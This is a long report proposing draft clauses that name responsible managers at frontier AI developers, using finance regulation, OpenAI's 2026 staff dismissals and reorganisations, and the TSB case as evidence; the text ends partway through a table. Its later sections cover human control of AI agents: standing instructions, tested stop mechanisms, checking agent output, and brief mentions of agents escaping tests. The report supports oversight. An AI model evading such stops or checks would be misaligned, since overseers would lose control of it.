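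Attaching responsibility to what a person does works better. The draft clause on release already makes anyone who reverses a refusal responsible, in writing, for the result. A regulator could extend this to anyone, whatever their title, who gives an instruction that a holder follows against the holder's own judgement. Holders would need to record such instructions. Some will hesitate to write down a founder's remark in a corridor, but they will have a strong reason to do so, because they may later want to show that the decision was not really theirs.

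### Contact with regulators and evaluators

Apart from the question of expertise, a policy chief is a poor choice for release decisions because part of the job is to keep governments friendly. Constantin writes that Cuéllar was appointed amid a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls. An executive in that position might be tempted to offer a government early access to a model, or to delay an awkward release until after a vote, for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

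The same skills make the policy chief a good choice to manage contact with regulators and outside evaluators. Someone has to track what each authority asked for and whether the company answered. The policy chief should not decide the content of the answers, because a person whose success depends on good relations has a reason to soften them. The draft clause on capability assessments makes its holder responsible for the accuracy of answers to evaluators. The following clause, also an original draft and not taken from any law or company policy, covers the rest of the responsibility for these contacts.

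> The holder is responsible for managing the company's contact with regulators and outside evaluators. This responsibility includes (a) recording each request, who must answer it and when they did; (b) writing rules on what staff may share with each evaluator, with examples, and answering questions about those rules within one working day; (c) passing on answers without changing their substance; and (d) telling the board and any parent company about any concern a regulator or evaluator raises, within five working days of its being raised. An employee who follows the rules, or the holder's advice about them, does not breach any company policy on confidential information. This responsibility does not include judging what a model can do or deciding whether to release it or report an incident. The holder must not investigate or discipline staff for what they tell a regulator or evaluator.

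Employees may still have to make quick judgements in a conversation with an evaluator, and no set of examples will cover every question. The one-day deadline in (b) gives them a way to get help. The last sentence of the clause responds to what happened at OpenAI in the autumn.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers then published a letter, and OpenAI defended its decision on 9 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts.

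OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the researchers had shared or with whom.

Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

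In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed three bodies that oversee safety at the company, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact and that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They also denied leaking to the press. They worried most that their former colleagues could no longer tell which conduct might get them dismissed.

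The public evidence does not show who is right. The dismissals came about a month after METR published a detailed report on the incident, which is equally consistent with retaliation and with an ordinary investigation into how information had left the company. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the details, including the researchers' privacy. Both sides also have an interest in having their version believed.

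Either account supports giving different managers responsibility for contact with METR and for protecting staff who raise concerns. A manager responsible for contact with METR has an interest in controlling what METR hears, and a candid employee can make his work much harder. If he also protects staff who raise concerns, he has to judge a dispute in which he is a party. Even if he judges it fairly, other employees have little reason to believe it.

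Ordinary whistleblower protection fits this case poorly. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks when they report certain concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described those concerns as violations of the law and specific, substantial dangers to the public. METR is not a public authority, and Korbak's contact with it was part of his work, so a dispute about how he did that work may fall outside the law. Similarly, the Code's example of a healthy risk culture opposes retaliation against people who give information to "competent authorities".

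### Protecting staff who raise concerns

UK banks and insurers must appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a non-executive director, who oversees the independence and effectiveness of the firm's arrangements for raising concerns. The champion does not need to handle each complaint. An AI developer could create the same post and also give the champion the power to review a dismissal before it takes effect.

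> The holder must be a director who has no executive post and does not report to anyone who has one. The holder is responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors can safely raise concerns about severe risks from the company's models. This responsibility includes (a) keeping at least two channels for concerns, one of them anonymous; (b) ensuring that nobody investigates a concern about their own work; (c) reporting to the board every three months on these concerns and the company's response; and (d) reviewing any plan to dismiss, demote or cut the pay of a person who has raised a concern, or dealt with a regulator or outside evaluator, in the previous 12 months. The company must give that person and the holder a written reason that identifies the rule or standard at issue. The holder may see all the evidence, take independent legal advice at the company's expense and delay the plan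 for up to 15 working days. If the holder objects, only the board may approve the plan. The company may cut off the person's access to sensitive information during the review but must continue to pay them. This responsibility does not include managing contact with regulators and evaluators.

Some poor performers would probably raise trivial concerns to delay dismissal, and employers will object to this. But the delay is at most three weeks unless the director objects, and the company can remove access on the first day. The number of reviews should also be manageable. If 150 of the hypothetical lab's employees raised concerns or dealt with evaluators in a year, and the company would ordinarily dismiss or demote 6% of them, the director would review nine cases.

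A harder problem is that a part-time director relies on the company for evidence and may know the executives socially, so the choice of director matters. At Anthropic, the director chosen should not be the chair, because the policy chief, who would be responsible for contact with evaluators, reports to her.

If OpenAI had applied these two clauses, Korbak could have asked the policy chief in advance what he was allowed to tell METR. Before the dismissal, the director would have asked which rule Korbak had broken and whether he had followed any advice about it. If he had clearly broken a rule, he would still have been dismissed, but about three weeks later, with a written reason and after someone outside management had checked the decision. If the rules were as unclear as the researchers suggest, the director could have objected, and the board would have had to decide whether to dismiss Korbak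 anyway.

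## Keeping the statements accurate when teams and roles change

A responsibilities map can become inaccurate within a month of a company signing it. Banks have this problem too, but a bank that reorganises its compliance department will still have a head of compliance, whereas a reorganisation at an AI developer may eliminate a named manager's post altogether.

### OpenAI's safety posts, 2024 to 2026

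OpenAI is the best-documented case. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, traced changes in OpenAI's safety leadership up to April 2025. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cover later changes. OpenAI did not have to write statements of responsibilities, so the last column gives invented examples of what they might have contained.

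| Date | What changed | Wording that would have become false |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, and both leaders left | "The leaders of Superalignment are responsible for research on controlling future models" |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of Preparedness to research on reasoning | "Mądry is responsible for assessing catastrophic risks" |
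| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, who had led safety systems, left | Any duty in Weng's name |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Mądry's successor, gave up the post, and several teams took on the work | "The head of Preparedness is responsible for assessing catastrophic risks" |
| February 2026 | OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness and disbanded its mission alignment team | "The head of mission alignment is responsible for..." |
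| April to May 2026 | Greg Brockman took over product from Fidji Simo, at first only during her medical leave | "Simo is responsible for product" |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left, and the safety teams moved under a research executive | "The head of safety systems is independent of research" |
| End of July 2026 | Separate leaders took charge of different catastrophic risks | "One team assesses all catastrophic risks" |

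Responsibility for assessing catastrophic risks at OpenAI changed four times in two years. In December 2025, the company advertised for a head of Preparedness, whose job included running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nobody had held that title since March. Dylan Scandinaro's appointment ended the vacancy after about ten months (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). A former employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises "or who was working on it".

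Company announcements did not reliably show who held which role. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced wider duties for three leaders on 24 March 2025. Candela left his post at about the same time, but the public learned of it three weeks later, from his LinkedIn page.

The last change in the table is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that different people now lead the work on different risks. But OpenAI did not identify the executive above them until it wanted to rebut a news story.

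Committees change as well. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after dissolving Superalignment, according to Fortune (2024). *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member until September 2024, when the company made the committee independent. By April 2025, three of the committee's five original staff experts had left OpenAI or changed jobs. A statement that assigned a decision to "the committee" would have given it to a largely different group within a year.

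Some people also do work that their title does not suggest. The Information's March 2026 organisation chart of OpenAI describes Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, as spending most of his time writing code. A week or so later he was running product. By August, with his title unchanged, he was getting more involved at every level of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

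OpenAI attracts more press coverage than its rivals, so it may not reorganise much more often than they do. Anthropic replaced its heads of technology and product within four months, in October 2025 and January 2026. But there is no comparable public record of safety roles at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### What the FCA requires after a change

Since 24 April 2026 the FCA has required a firm to revise its own copy of a statement immediately after a significant change, even if the firm never has to send the FCA the new version. The firm may then send its revised statements together, once every six months. If a change comes shortly before the end of a six-month period, the firm can wait until the end of the next one. It need send only the latest version, and if it reverses a change within the period, it need not send anything.

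The rules give examples of significant changes but no complete definition. Adding, moving or removing a prescribed responsibility may be significant, as may starting or ceasing to share one. For other changes, the test is whether the manager's job has changed significantly. The FCA considers how important the affected functions are, whether the manager has become more or less senior or taken on another part of the business, and whether the kind of tasks they do has changed.

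New appointments and departures have their own forms, so the six-month allowance mainly affects transfers between managers the FCA has already approved, which are very common in a reorganisation. Firms must also report some changes sooner under other rules, such as the principle that they must be open with their regulator.

A manager's temporary absence is always a significant change if it lasts more than 12 weeks, and so is the manager's return from it. A shorter absence is a significant change only if the firm moves a prescribed responsibility, and even then the firm need not tell the FCA if the manager is back by week 12. The Bank of England's *PS12/26* describes a related rule that lets firms cover temporary or unforeseen vacancies for 12 weeks. Firms used to need the regulator's approval of a replacement within that time. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that firms now need only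 apply for approval within the 12 weeks, and the replacement can carry on until the regulator decides.

Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI would have tested these rules. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported on 3 April that she would be away for "several weeks". Brockman took over product, and three other executives divided responsibility for business and operations. Twelve weeks from that report ended on 26 June. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) reported that Simo announced on 9 July, 97 days after the Axios report, that she would not return to the job full-time.

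A bank in OpenAI's position would have had to act well before week 12. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman took permanent charge of product strategy in May, when OpenAI still expected Simo to return. Both their statements would have been wrong from that day, about six weeks into her absence. A limit based on the length of an absence does not cover a temporary arrangement that becomes permanent before the limit is reached.

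The FCA also requires banks, insurers and larger firms to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information needed for the job. Its guidance suggests that the predecessor write a handover note that includes opinions, priorities and unresolved concerns as well as facts. Firms keep old versions of their statements and maps because a regulator investigating a failure needs to know who was responsible when it happened. For example, to find out who should have noticed Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a misuse classifier, an investigator would need every version that applied during those months.

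### Whether six months is too long

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave the best reason to think so. In a July 2026 memo quoted by Zeff, of Wired, he told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly". He concluded that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that week and announced Astra by September.

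The rule on reversed changes is a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose the head of research takes over release decisions on 1 August, approves a model on 20 August and hands the duty back on 15 September. The company's own copies would record both transfers. But the six-month policy would never require the company to report either transfer to the regulator, which might not learn that the head of research had approved a release unless it asked. At a bank, a six-week transfer usually matters less because most duties concern continuing work.

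The FCA relaxed its reporting deadlines to reduce paperwork, which is sensible for a regulator of tens of thousands of firms. A regulator of frontier AI developers might oversee ten firms and could read each change as it came in. It should still require fast reporting only for changes to the most important duties: the safety framework, release, capability assessments, model weights and incidents. Other changes could wait six months.

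### Posts, models or decisions

A drafter can attach a duty to a post, a model or a decision. A post-based duty might read, "The head of Preparedness is responsible for capability assessments." A model-based duty would name someone for each large training run, and that person would answer for the resulting model until the company deleted the last copy. Under a decision-based duty, a step such as restarting testing would be invalid until someone with authority signed for it. The signer would then answer for the result.

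The table shows who would have been responsible for four tasks at the end of July 2026 if OpenAI had used each method before that month's reorganisation.

| Task | Post-based duty | Model-based duty | Decision-based duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a new model's hacking ability | Unclear, because separate leaders now do the work | The person named for that model | Whoever signs for its release, but only when someone proposes one |
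| Retesting a model already on sale | Unclear, for the same reason | The person named for that model, if still at the company | Nobody, until someone proposes a change |
| Maintaining the test environment | Nobody, unless a post's duties include it | Nobody, because every model uses it | Nobody, until someone proposes a change |
| Restarting hacking tests | Unclear | Several people, if the tests cover several models | Whoever signs for the restart |

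The post-based duty leaves the most serious gap, because this kind of reorganisation changes posts. The head of Preparedness could keep the title while other people ran the tests, or the company could abolish the title and leave the duty with nobody. Even a post that survives may change in a way that matters. The post of head of safety systems still existed after July, but its holder reported to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety.

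Duties tied to a particular model survive a reorganisation well. They work less well for anything that models share, such as the test environment where the Hugging Face incident began. A developer that trains five large models a year and keeps each for three years would also have 15 people to track. Some of them would be junior, and each might be reluctant to find fault with a model they had worked on. Companies would argue over whether a retrained version was the same model.

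Duties tied to specific decisions fail most safely, because a step that nobody has signed for cannot go ahead. But they do not cover neglect. When an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May, nobody had to approve anything, so a rule about approvals would not have made anyone responsible for following up.

Statements work best when they tie responsibility to decisions for steps that someone has to approve, and assign continuing work, such as monitoring, to a named person. The draft clauses already follow this division. The company should also keep a list of who does the continuing work on each model. A statement can mention a post to help readers, but the post should not determine who is responsible.

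Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person named on a decision to be someone the company "cannot" replace "to erase the trail". A company has to be free to replace its managers, so the practical equivalent is that managers who leave a role remain answerable for what happened while they held it.

### Who holds a duty that has lost its holder

Some duties will still lose their holder, usually when someone leaves without warning, and filling a post can take a long time. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that OpenAI's top communications job was vacant for ten months and that Hazelbaker had turned it down in the spring.

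The chief executive is the best default holder of unassigned responsibilities because no one else can both appoint a successor and move the budget. The draft clause for the safety chief already makes her responsible for four matters until the company assigns them. That works for first appointments but not afterwards, because the safety chief may be the one who leaves. The chief executive also needs a backup, because chief executives can leave suddenly too. In November 2023, OpenAI had two interim chief executives in the five days between Altman's dismissal and his return.

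The following clause is an original model draft and not the text of any law or company policy.

> The company must revise every affected statement of responsibilities, and the responsibilities map, before it transfers a responsibility. If a holder leaves without warning, the company has one working day to make these revisions. A responsibility passes to a new holder only when that person accepts it in a signed and dated record. Until then, the chief executive holds any responsibility without a holder, and any activity that neither the company nor another clause assigns to someone. If there is no chief executive, the chair of the board holds them instead. A deputy named in advance may act for an absent holder for up to 12 weeks. The company must send the regulator each revised statement about the safety framework, release decisions, capability assessments, model weights or incident response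 within two working days, even if it later reverses the change. It may send other revisions every six months. Nobody may approve a release while a statement about any of those five subjects is inaccurate. While the chief executive holds responsibility for capability assessments by default, only the board may approve a release. Each holder must keep a handover note that lists unfinished tests, known security gaps, unanswered objections, promises to regulators and standing instructions to AI agents. The company must keep every version of these documents for ten years, with the dates on which it applied.

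Under this clause, splitting up a team does not transfer a responsibility. If Jain had accepted responsibility for the capability assessments in July, she would have kept it when separate leaders took over the different risks, unless each leader had signed for a part. Managers have to write the handover note before anyone plans to leave, since a manager who resigns after an argument may not write a good one. The note lists security gaps, so access to it should be as limited as access to the gap records.

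The ban on releases gives the company a commercial reason to keep its documents accurate. Delaying a launch over a misspelt name would be too harsh, so a regulator would have to define inaccuracy as an error about who holds a duty or what it covers.

Companies can also come to rely on the default to the chief executive. A company could leave three posts empty and truthfully state that the chief executive was responsible for all of them. The requirement for board approval of releases discourages this for capability assessments, where the conflict of interest is worst. For the other duties, the reasonable steps test would have to discourage it. A chief executive who had held incident response by default for eight months would find it hard to show that he had tried to fill the post.

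### Work that moves to AI agents

Responsibility can become unclear even if every manager stays in place, because the work may move from people to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The exact percentage is uncertain because Anthropic used ratings from its own models, but the increase is too large to ignore. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also hoped to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

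Anthropic's increase took six months, the same as the FCA's reporting period. A head of research whose statement was accurate in February would have been supervising a different kind of work by August, even if no team or title had changed. The FCA's test could cover this because it applies to changes in the kind of tasks a manager does. A regulator of AI developers should state explicitly that a large shift of work to agents counts as a significant change.

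A holder can delegate tasks to an AI agent, as to an employee, but keeps the responsibility. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control needs someone who can notice trouble, object to a decision and halt or undo it, and who will suffer personally for failing to act. An agent might notice, object and intervene well, but a regulator cannot fine it, ban it from the industry or reduce its pay, and the company can retrain or delete it before anyone questions it. Its answers might also contain the same fault that the regulator was investigating. If responsibility could pass to an agent, the company could remove the accountable person by automating the job.

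Agents also make turnover more dangerous. A standing instruction, which tells an agent to keep doing something until further notice, can remain in force long after the person who wrote it has left. An employee whose manager leaves will usually ask the new one whether to carry on, but an agent may continue for months with permissions that nobody now at the company remembers granting.

The next clause, also written for this report, could apply to every holder.

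> A holder may use AI agents for tasks under a responsibility but remains responsible for what they do. An agent may not sign a record, accept a risk or make a decision that these clauses reserve for a person. For each standing instruction to an agent, the holder must record (a) its exact wording and who approved it; (b) which model carries it out, and which systems that model can read or change; (c) whether the agent may give instructions to other agents; (d) who can stop it, and when someone last tested the stop; (e) what share of the work people check, and how; and (f) an expiry date within 90 days. If the holder changes, the new holder must approve, amend or end each instruction within ten working days. Any instruction that nobody has approved by then will end, except that the chief executive may extend by up to 30 days an instruction that protects people or systems. A change in the share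 of work that agents do is significant if it alters what the holder can realistically check.

The exception matters because some agents will be guarding model weights or monitoring tests for escapes. Switching one off because the security chief resigned could leave the company exposed at a bad moment.

Most holders will struggle with item (e). Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish both how long it takes to build something and how long it takes to check it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete 400 experiments a week and researchers can properly check 60. The holder can honestly report that people check 15% of the work. If the agents then double their output and the team stays the same size, the share falls to 7.5%. The statement "researchers review the agents' experiments" has become much less true, even though nobody decided to check less.

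A holder will probably have to use a second AI system to check the rest. The record should show this, because two models from the same developer may miss the same mistakes. Recording every instruction could become a burden at a company with thousands of agents. To reduce it, one record could cover a group of agents with the same instructions and permissions, and agents that can only read public documents could be exempt.

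### The cost to useful reorganisation

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), Chen argued for moving OpenAI's safety teams under research so that safety work would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate safety team may hear about a model only when it is nearly finished. If formal statements had made the company hesitate over a good reorganisation, they would have made its models less safe.

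Rewriting the statements would not take long. If a company reorganised every two months and each reorganisation changed three 300-word statements, it would rewrite 18 statements a year, or about 5,400 words. Getting managers to accept the duties would take longer. A manager who is offered a neglected monitoring system along with a new team may refuse to sign until someone repairs it. That is a good reason to delay the reorganisation, and the chief executive remains responsible in the meantime. The greater danger is that managers will resist giving up responsibilities more strongly once a regulator has a document describing them.

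Prior approval would cause far more delay than notification. UK regulators vet senior managers before they take up a post, and an AI developer that had to wait weeks for each approval might leave bad arrangements in place to avoid the process. It would be better to start with notification and let the regulator object afterwards.

The draft clauses would block one kind of reorganisation. Glaese could not have held the responsibility for capability assessments after July, because her post combined safety with research. OpenAI could still have moved the safety teams into her department and involved them from the start of each project, as Chen wanted. But someone outside research, with enough staff to check the assessments, would have had to sign them. That person might not have learned of problems as early as the teams did. This would have depended mostly on whether Glaese's staff felt free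 to talk to that person.

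## What experience in finance shows about named responsibilities

The draft clauses for AI developers are based on the assumption that a written duty makes a difference once a named person has accepted it. UK banks have worked with such duties since 2016 and Australian banks since 2018. Their experience is fairly good evidence that naming people makes it clearer who answers for what. The evidence that it makes firms safer or better behaved is much weaker, mostly because researchers have relied on people's opinions.

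### The PRA's survey of the firms it supervises

The main official study is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Early that year the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. At each firm, the senior manager who oversaw the regime answered one part and the unit that ran it answered the other.

| Effect of the regime | Who reported it | What it is evidence about |
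|---|---|---|
| Better handovers between managers | 94% of firms | Clarity |
| Clearer board responsibilities | 79% of firms | Clarity |
| Easier to hold individuals to account, at least occasionally | 94% of firms | Clarity, and willingness to use it |
| Better behaviour across the industry | 94% of senior managers, 96% of firms | Conduct |
| Better working practices among the manager and close colleagues | 83% of senior managers | Conduct |
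| Better culture at the firm | 71% of firms | Conduct |
| More risk aversion in the industry | Half of firms | Attitudes to risk |

Nearly all the senior managers thought the industry's behaviour had improved, but fewer had seen an improvement in their own workplace, and 14% had seen no change there. People know their own workplace better than the industry, so the lower rate of improvement reported there is probably more reliable.

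Banks have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The respondents also ran the regime at their firms, so a bad review would have partly been a review of their own work. The PRA acknowledged that a regulator's survey of regulated firms needs cautious reading. Reid complained in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions, but the sample size matters less than the respondents' incentives. If the replies had been a random sample, the margin of error on a figure of 94% would have been about four percentage points. Surveying all 1,500 institutions would have reduced that margin but left the incentives unchanged.

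Staff surveys avoid some of this problem. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The PRA reports that 58% agreed in 2016 and 66% in 2019. That is a real improvement if the two groups were comparable, but the survey had been expanding to more firms, and nobody surveyed similar employees whose leaders were outside the regime.

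Supervisors found the regime useful too. In an internal survey in 2019, around 70% said it had helped them hold individuals to account. In its letters to firms, the PRA increasingly asked for the name of the senior manager who would deal with a particular risk. A regulator that knows whom to ask can use a named duty in this way without imposing a penalty or proving fault.

Some firms told the PRA that certain prescribed responsibilities, including one on capital, funding and liquidity, were hard to assign to one person. *Diffused accountability*, an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, suggests that the tangible value of these regimes may be that firms describe responsibilities better and discover which ones are hard to assign. It also criticises the regimes for overlooking how often sophisticated firms make decisions collectively.

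The PRA had one source of harder data on consequences. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they cut bonuses or other variable pay. But the rules on cutting pay predated the regime, and the PRA could not confirm that named responsibilities had added anything to them.

### The Australian study

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime applied to the largest banks from July 2018 and to the others a year later. The Financial Accountability Regime has since replaced it. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They found that senior executives felt more accountable and managed risk more actively and carefully as a result of the regime. In *Before the horse has bolted*, an article for company directors, Sheedy adds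 that junior staff copied the executives' habits.

This study is independent of the regulator, which makes it more persuasive than the PRA's survey. But Sheedy's conference presentation, in *Risk Governance*, describes the interviewees as risk, compliance and assurance executives, 18 of whom held registered responsibilities. The regime gave people in those jobs more influence, so they had some reason to like it. The regime also required banks to defer bonuses and cut them after bad outcomes. It began while a royal commission was exposing misconduct at the same banks, so interviews cannot separate the effect of a named duty from that of the threat of losing a bonus or a public scandal.

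One interviewee described how a firm wrote five or six case studies and worked through them with several accountable executives in workshops lasting some hours. The executives learned where their responsibilities overlapped and who was responsible for which part. AI developers could run similar workshops at little expense before anyone signs a statement, using cases such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent escaping from a test.

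Researchers could have gathered better evidence on conduct by comparing losses, rule breaches or customer complaints at firms inside and outside the regimes as they were phased in. The UK regime covered banks almost three years before it fully covered insurers, and Australia's covered large banks a year before small ones. The PRA's evaluation did not include such a comparison. Governments are still making decisions without this evidence. When Switzerland considered its own regime after the Credit Suisse crisis, it commissioned PA Consulting to compare six jurisdictions and provide "insight and opinions" on what was effective.

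### Why the UK is cutting the regime back

The government began reviewing the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2023 and consulted on changes to the law in July 2025. HM Treasury (2025) cited the Chancellor's view that the regime had played a key role in improving standards and accountability but brought administrative costs and friction. According to the law firm HFW (2026), the concern was that some requirements did not improve governance or conduct enough to justify their cost. The government wants to halve the regime's overall burden, according to Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

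Certification, the yearly check that firms make on staff below the top level, has been cut back the most. Changes that the FCA (2026) brought into force in July removed overlapping certifications, which made up about 15% of certified roles. They also raised some thresholds by 30% for when a firm faces the strictest requirements. On 22 October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that this would save firms £229.9 million a year, or roughly £1,650 per person.

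The approval process for senior managers is also becoming lighter. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes shortening the three-month deadline for regulators to decide on an application. In October the FCA proposed that firms should only have to notify it of appointments to some senior roles. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people might be appointed.

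The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the October proposals as support for growth. The reforms are therefore weak evidence against named responsibilities. They mostly reduce the number of people the regime covers and the paperwork about them, while a small group of senior managers remains accountable. An AI regulator that began with ten developers and eight holders at each would track 80 people. Even if each person's paperwork cost a hundred times the £1,650 above, the total would be about £13 million a year, which is little for companies of this size.

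### Investigations and penalties

*When the music stops* (Oliveira, Walters and Zamil, 2023), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes how hard supervisors had found it to pinpoint top executives' role in misconduct. Penalties did not become common in the early years of named duties, as they might have if those duties had solved the problem.

| Regulator and period | Investigations | Outcome at the time |
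|---|---|---|
| PRA, January 2016 to late 2020 | 26 individuals | 16 investigations still open and one further case awaiting a tribunal |
| FCA, March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 opened | 11 closed without action, one fine |
| FCA, on 27 April 2022 | 47 open into senior managers, 16 into other individuals under the regime | Not yet known |

The FCA's earlier figures come from MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020), and the later ones from Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Both sets originally came from responses to freedom of information requests. The cases the PRA had completed by 2020 mainly concerned older rules, because investigations take years.

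By September 2020, four and a half years after the Senior Managers Regime began, the FCA had issued one fine under it. It fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The fine was for his own behaviour and did not depend on which area of the bank he was responsible for, so the FCA had not yet used an allocated responsibility to penalise a manager for a failure in that manager's area.

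Bovill, the consultancy that obtained the 2020 figures, thought they left the regime's effectiveness in question. The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly for supervision, and that most of its success has come from managers knowing their responsibilities and carrying them out. The figures fit either view, since few penalties could mean that managers behave well or that regulators rarely win.

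Firms' own disciplinary reports are just as hard to interpret. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 reports of firms disciplining senior managers for breaking conduct rules, although there were around 7,850 senior management roles. The PRA called the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to report.

### The TSB case

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customer data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and some lasted until December. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who was the bank's chief information officer during the move. His fine is the clearest public example of a penalty based on an allocated duty.

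The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out the responsibilities of Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of its migration to a new IT system. TSB had also split the prescribed responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules between him and another manager. His part included the relationship with SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent company. SABIS built the new system and relied on 85 suppliers of its own, with which TSB had no contracts.

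On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of its four critical suppliers had not yet confirmed that it was ready. The supplier confirmed this on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. Nearly all of these assurances mentioned outstanding tasks or tests.

A week later Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not SABIS's letter.

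The PRA found that the assurances were partly statements of good intention rather than of completed work. Abarca had not asked for updates or checked whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. He had also failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller transfers had problems. The PRA concluded that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB followed the outsourcing rules, but it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

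The penalty was £116,600, or 15% of his annual income of about £777,000. A 30% discount for settling reduced it to £81,620. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million, about 230 times as much.

### How the wording of his duty mattered

Some of Abarca's responsibilities were very general, such as providing "leadership and strategic direction" to the technology staff and helping to "digitise TSB". A regulator could hardly prove that someone had failed to provide strategic direction, and the PRA based its finding on his duty about outsourcing instead. Rules outside the statement defined what that duty involved. They required TSB to check that a supplier had the ability and capacity to do the work, and to keep checking. The rules applied in full to suppliers in the same group, so Abarca had to scrutinise SABIS as he would an outside company.

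The way TSB split the duty also helped the PRA. Because his part covered SABIS by name, he could not say that the other manager was supposed to supervise it. The PRA's current guidance tells banks to share such a duty rather than split it, but the PRA described TSB's split in the notice without objecting. Splitting the duty by named supplier seems to have left no gap here.

The wording of Abarca's duties was not the only support for the PRA's case. He had personally signed the assurance to the board, and the PRA might have built a case on that signature even if his duties had been vaguer. He also settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reading of those duties. Macfarlanes points out that the PRA made direct findings about his own conduct, and leaves open whether a senior manager might be liable for failings by the people below. If an engineer at an AI developer quietly loosened a safeguard,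 the responsible manager's liability would depend on that question.

A similar assurance could easily reach an AI developer's board. An outside contractor might write that its tests of a model are nearly complete and that it expects no concerns, and the head of capability assessments might report this to the board as "testing is on track". The model clause below, written for this report and not taken from any law or company policy, applies the lesson.

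> Anyone who assures a holder or the board that a model, test or safeguard is ready must separate finished work from expected work, list every failed or unfinished test, and attach any supplier's statement the assurance relies on. They must correct the assurance if the facts change before the decision. A holder who relies on an assurance must record how they checked it.

This would have put SABIS's letter in front of TSB's directors. They might have gone ahead anyway, but they would have seen how much of the letter was about the future.

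### What AI developers lack

UK banks had a good deal in place before anyone named a responsible manager, and the duties depend on it.

| A UK bank has | A frontier AI developer has | What a duty for the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
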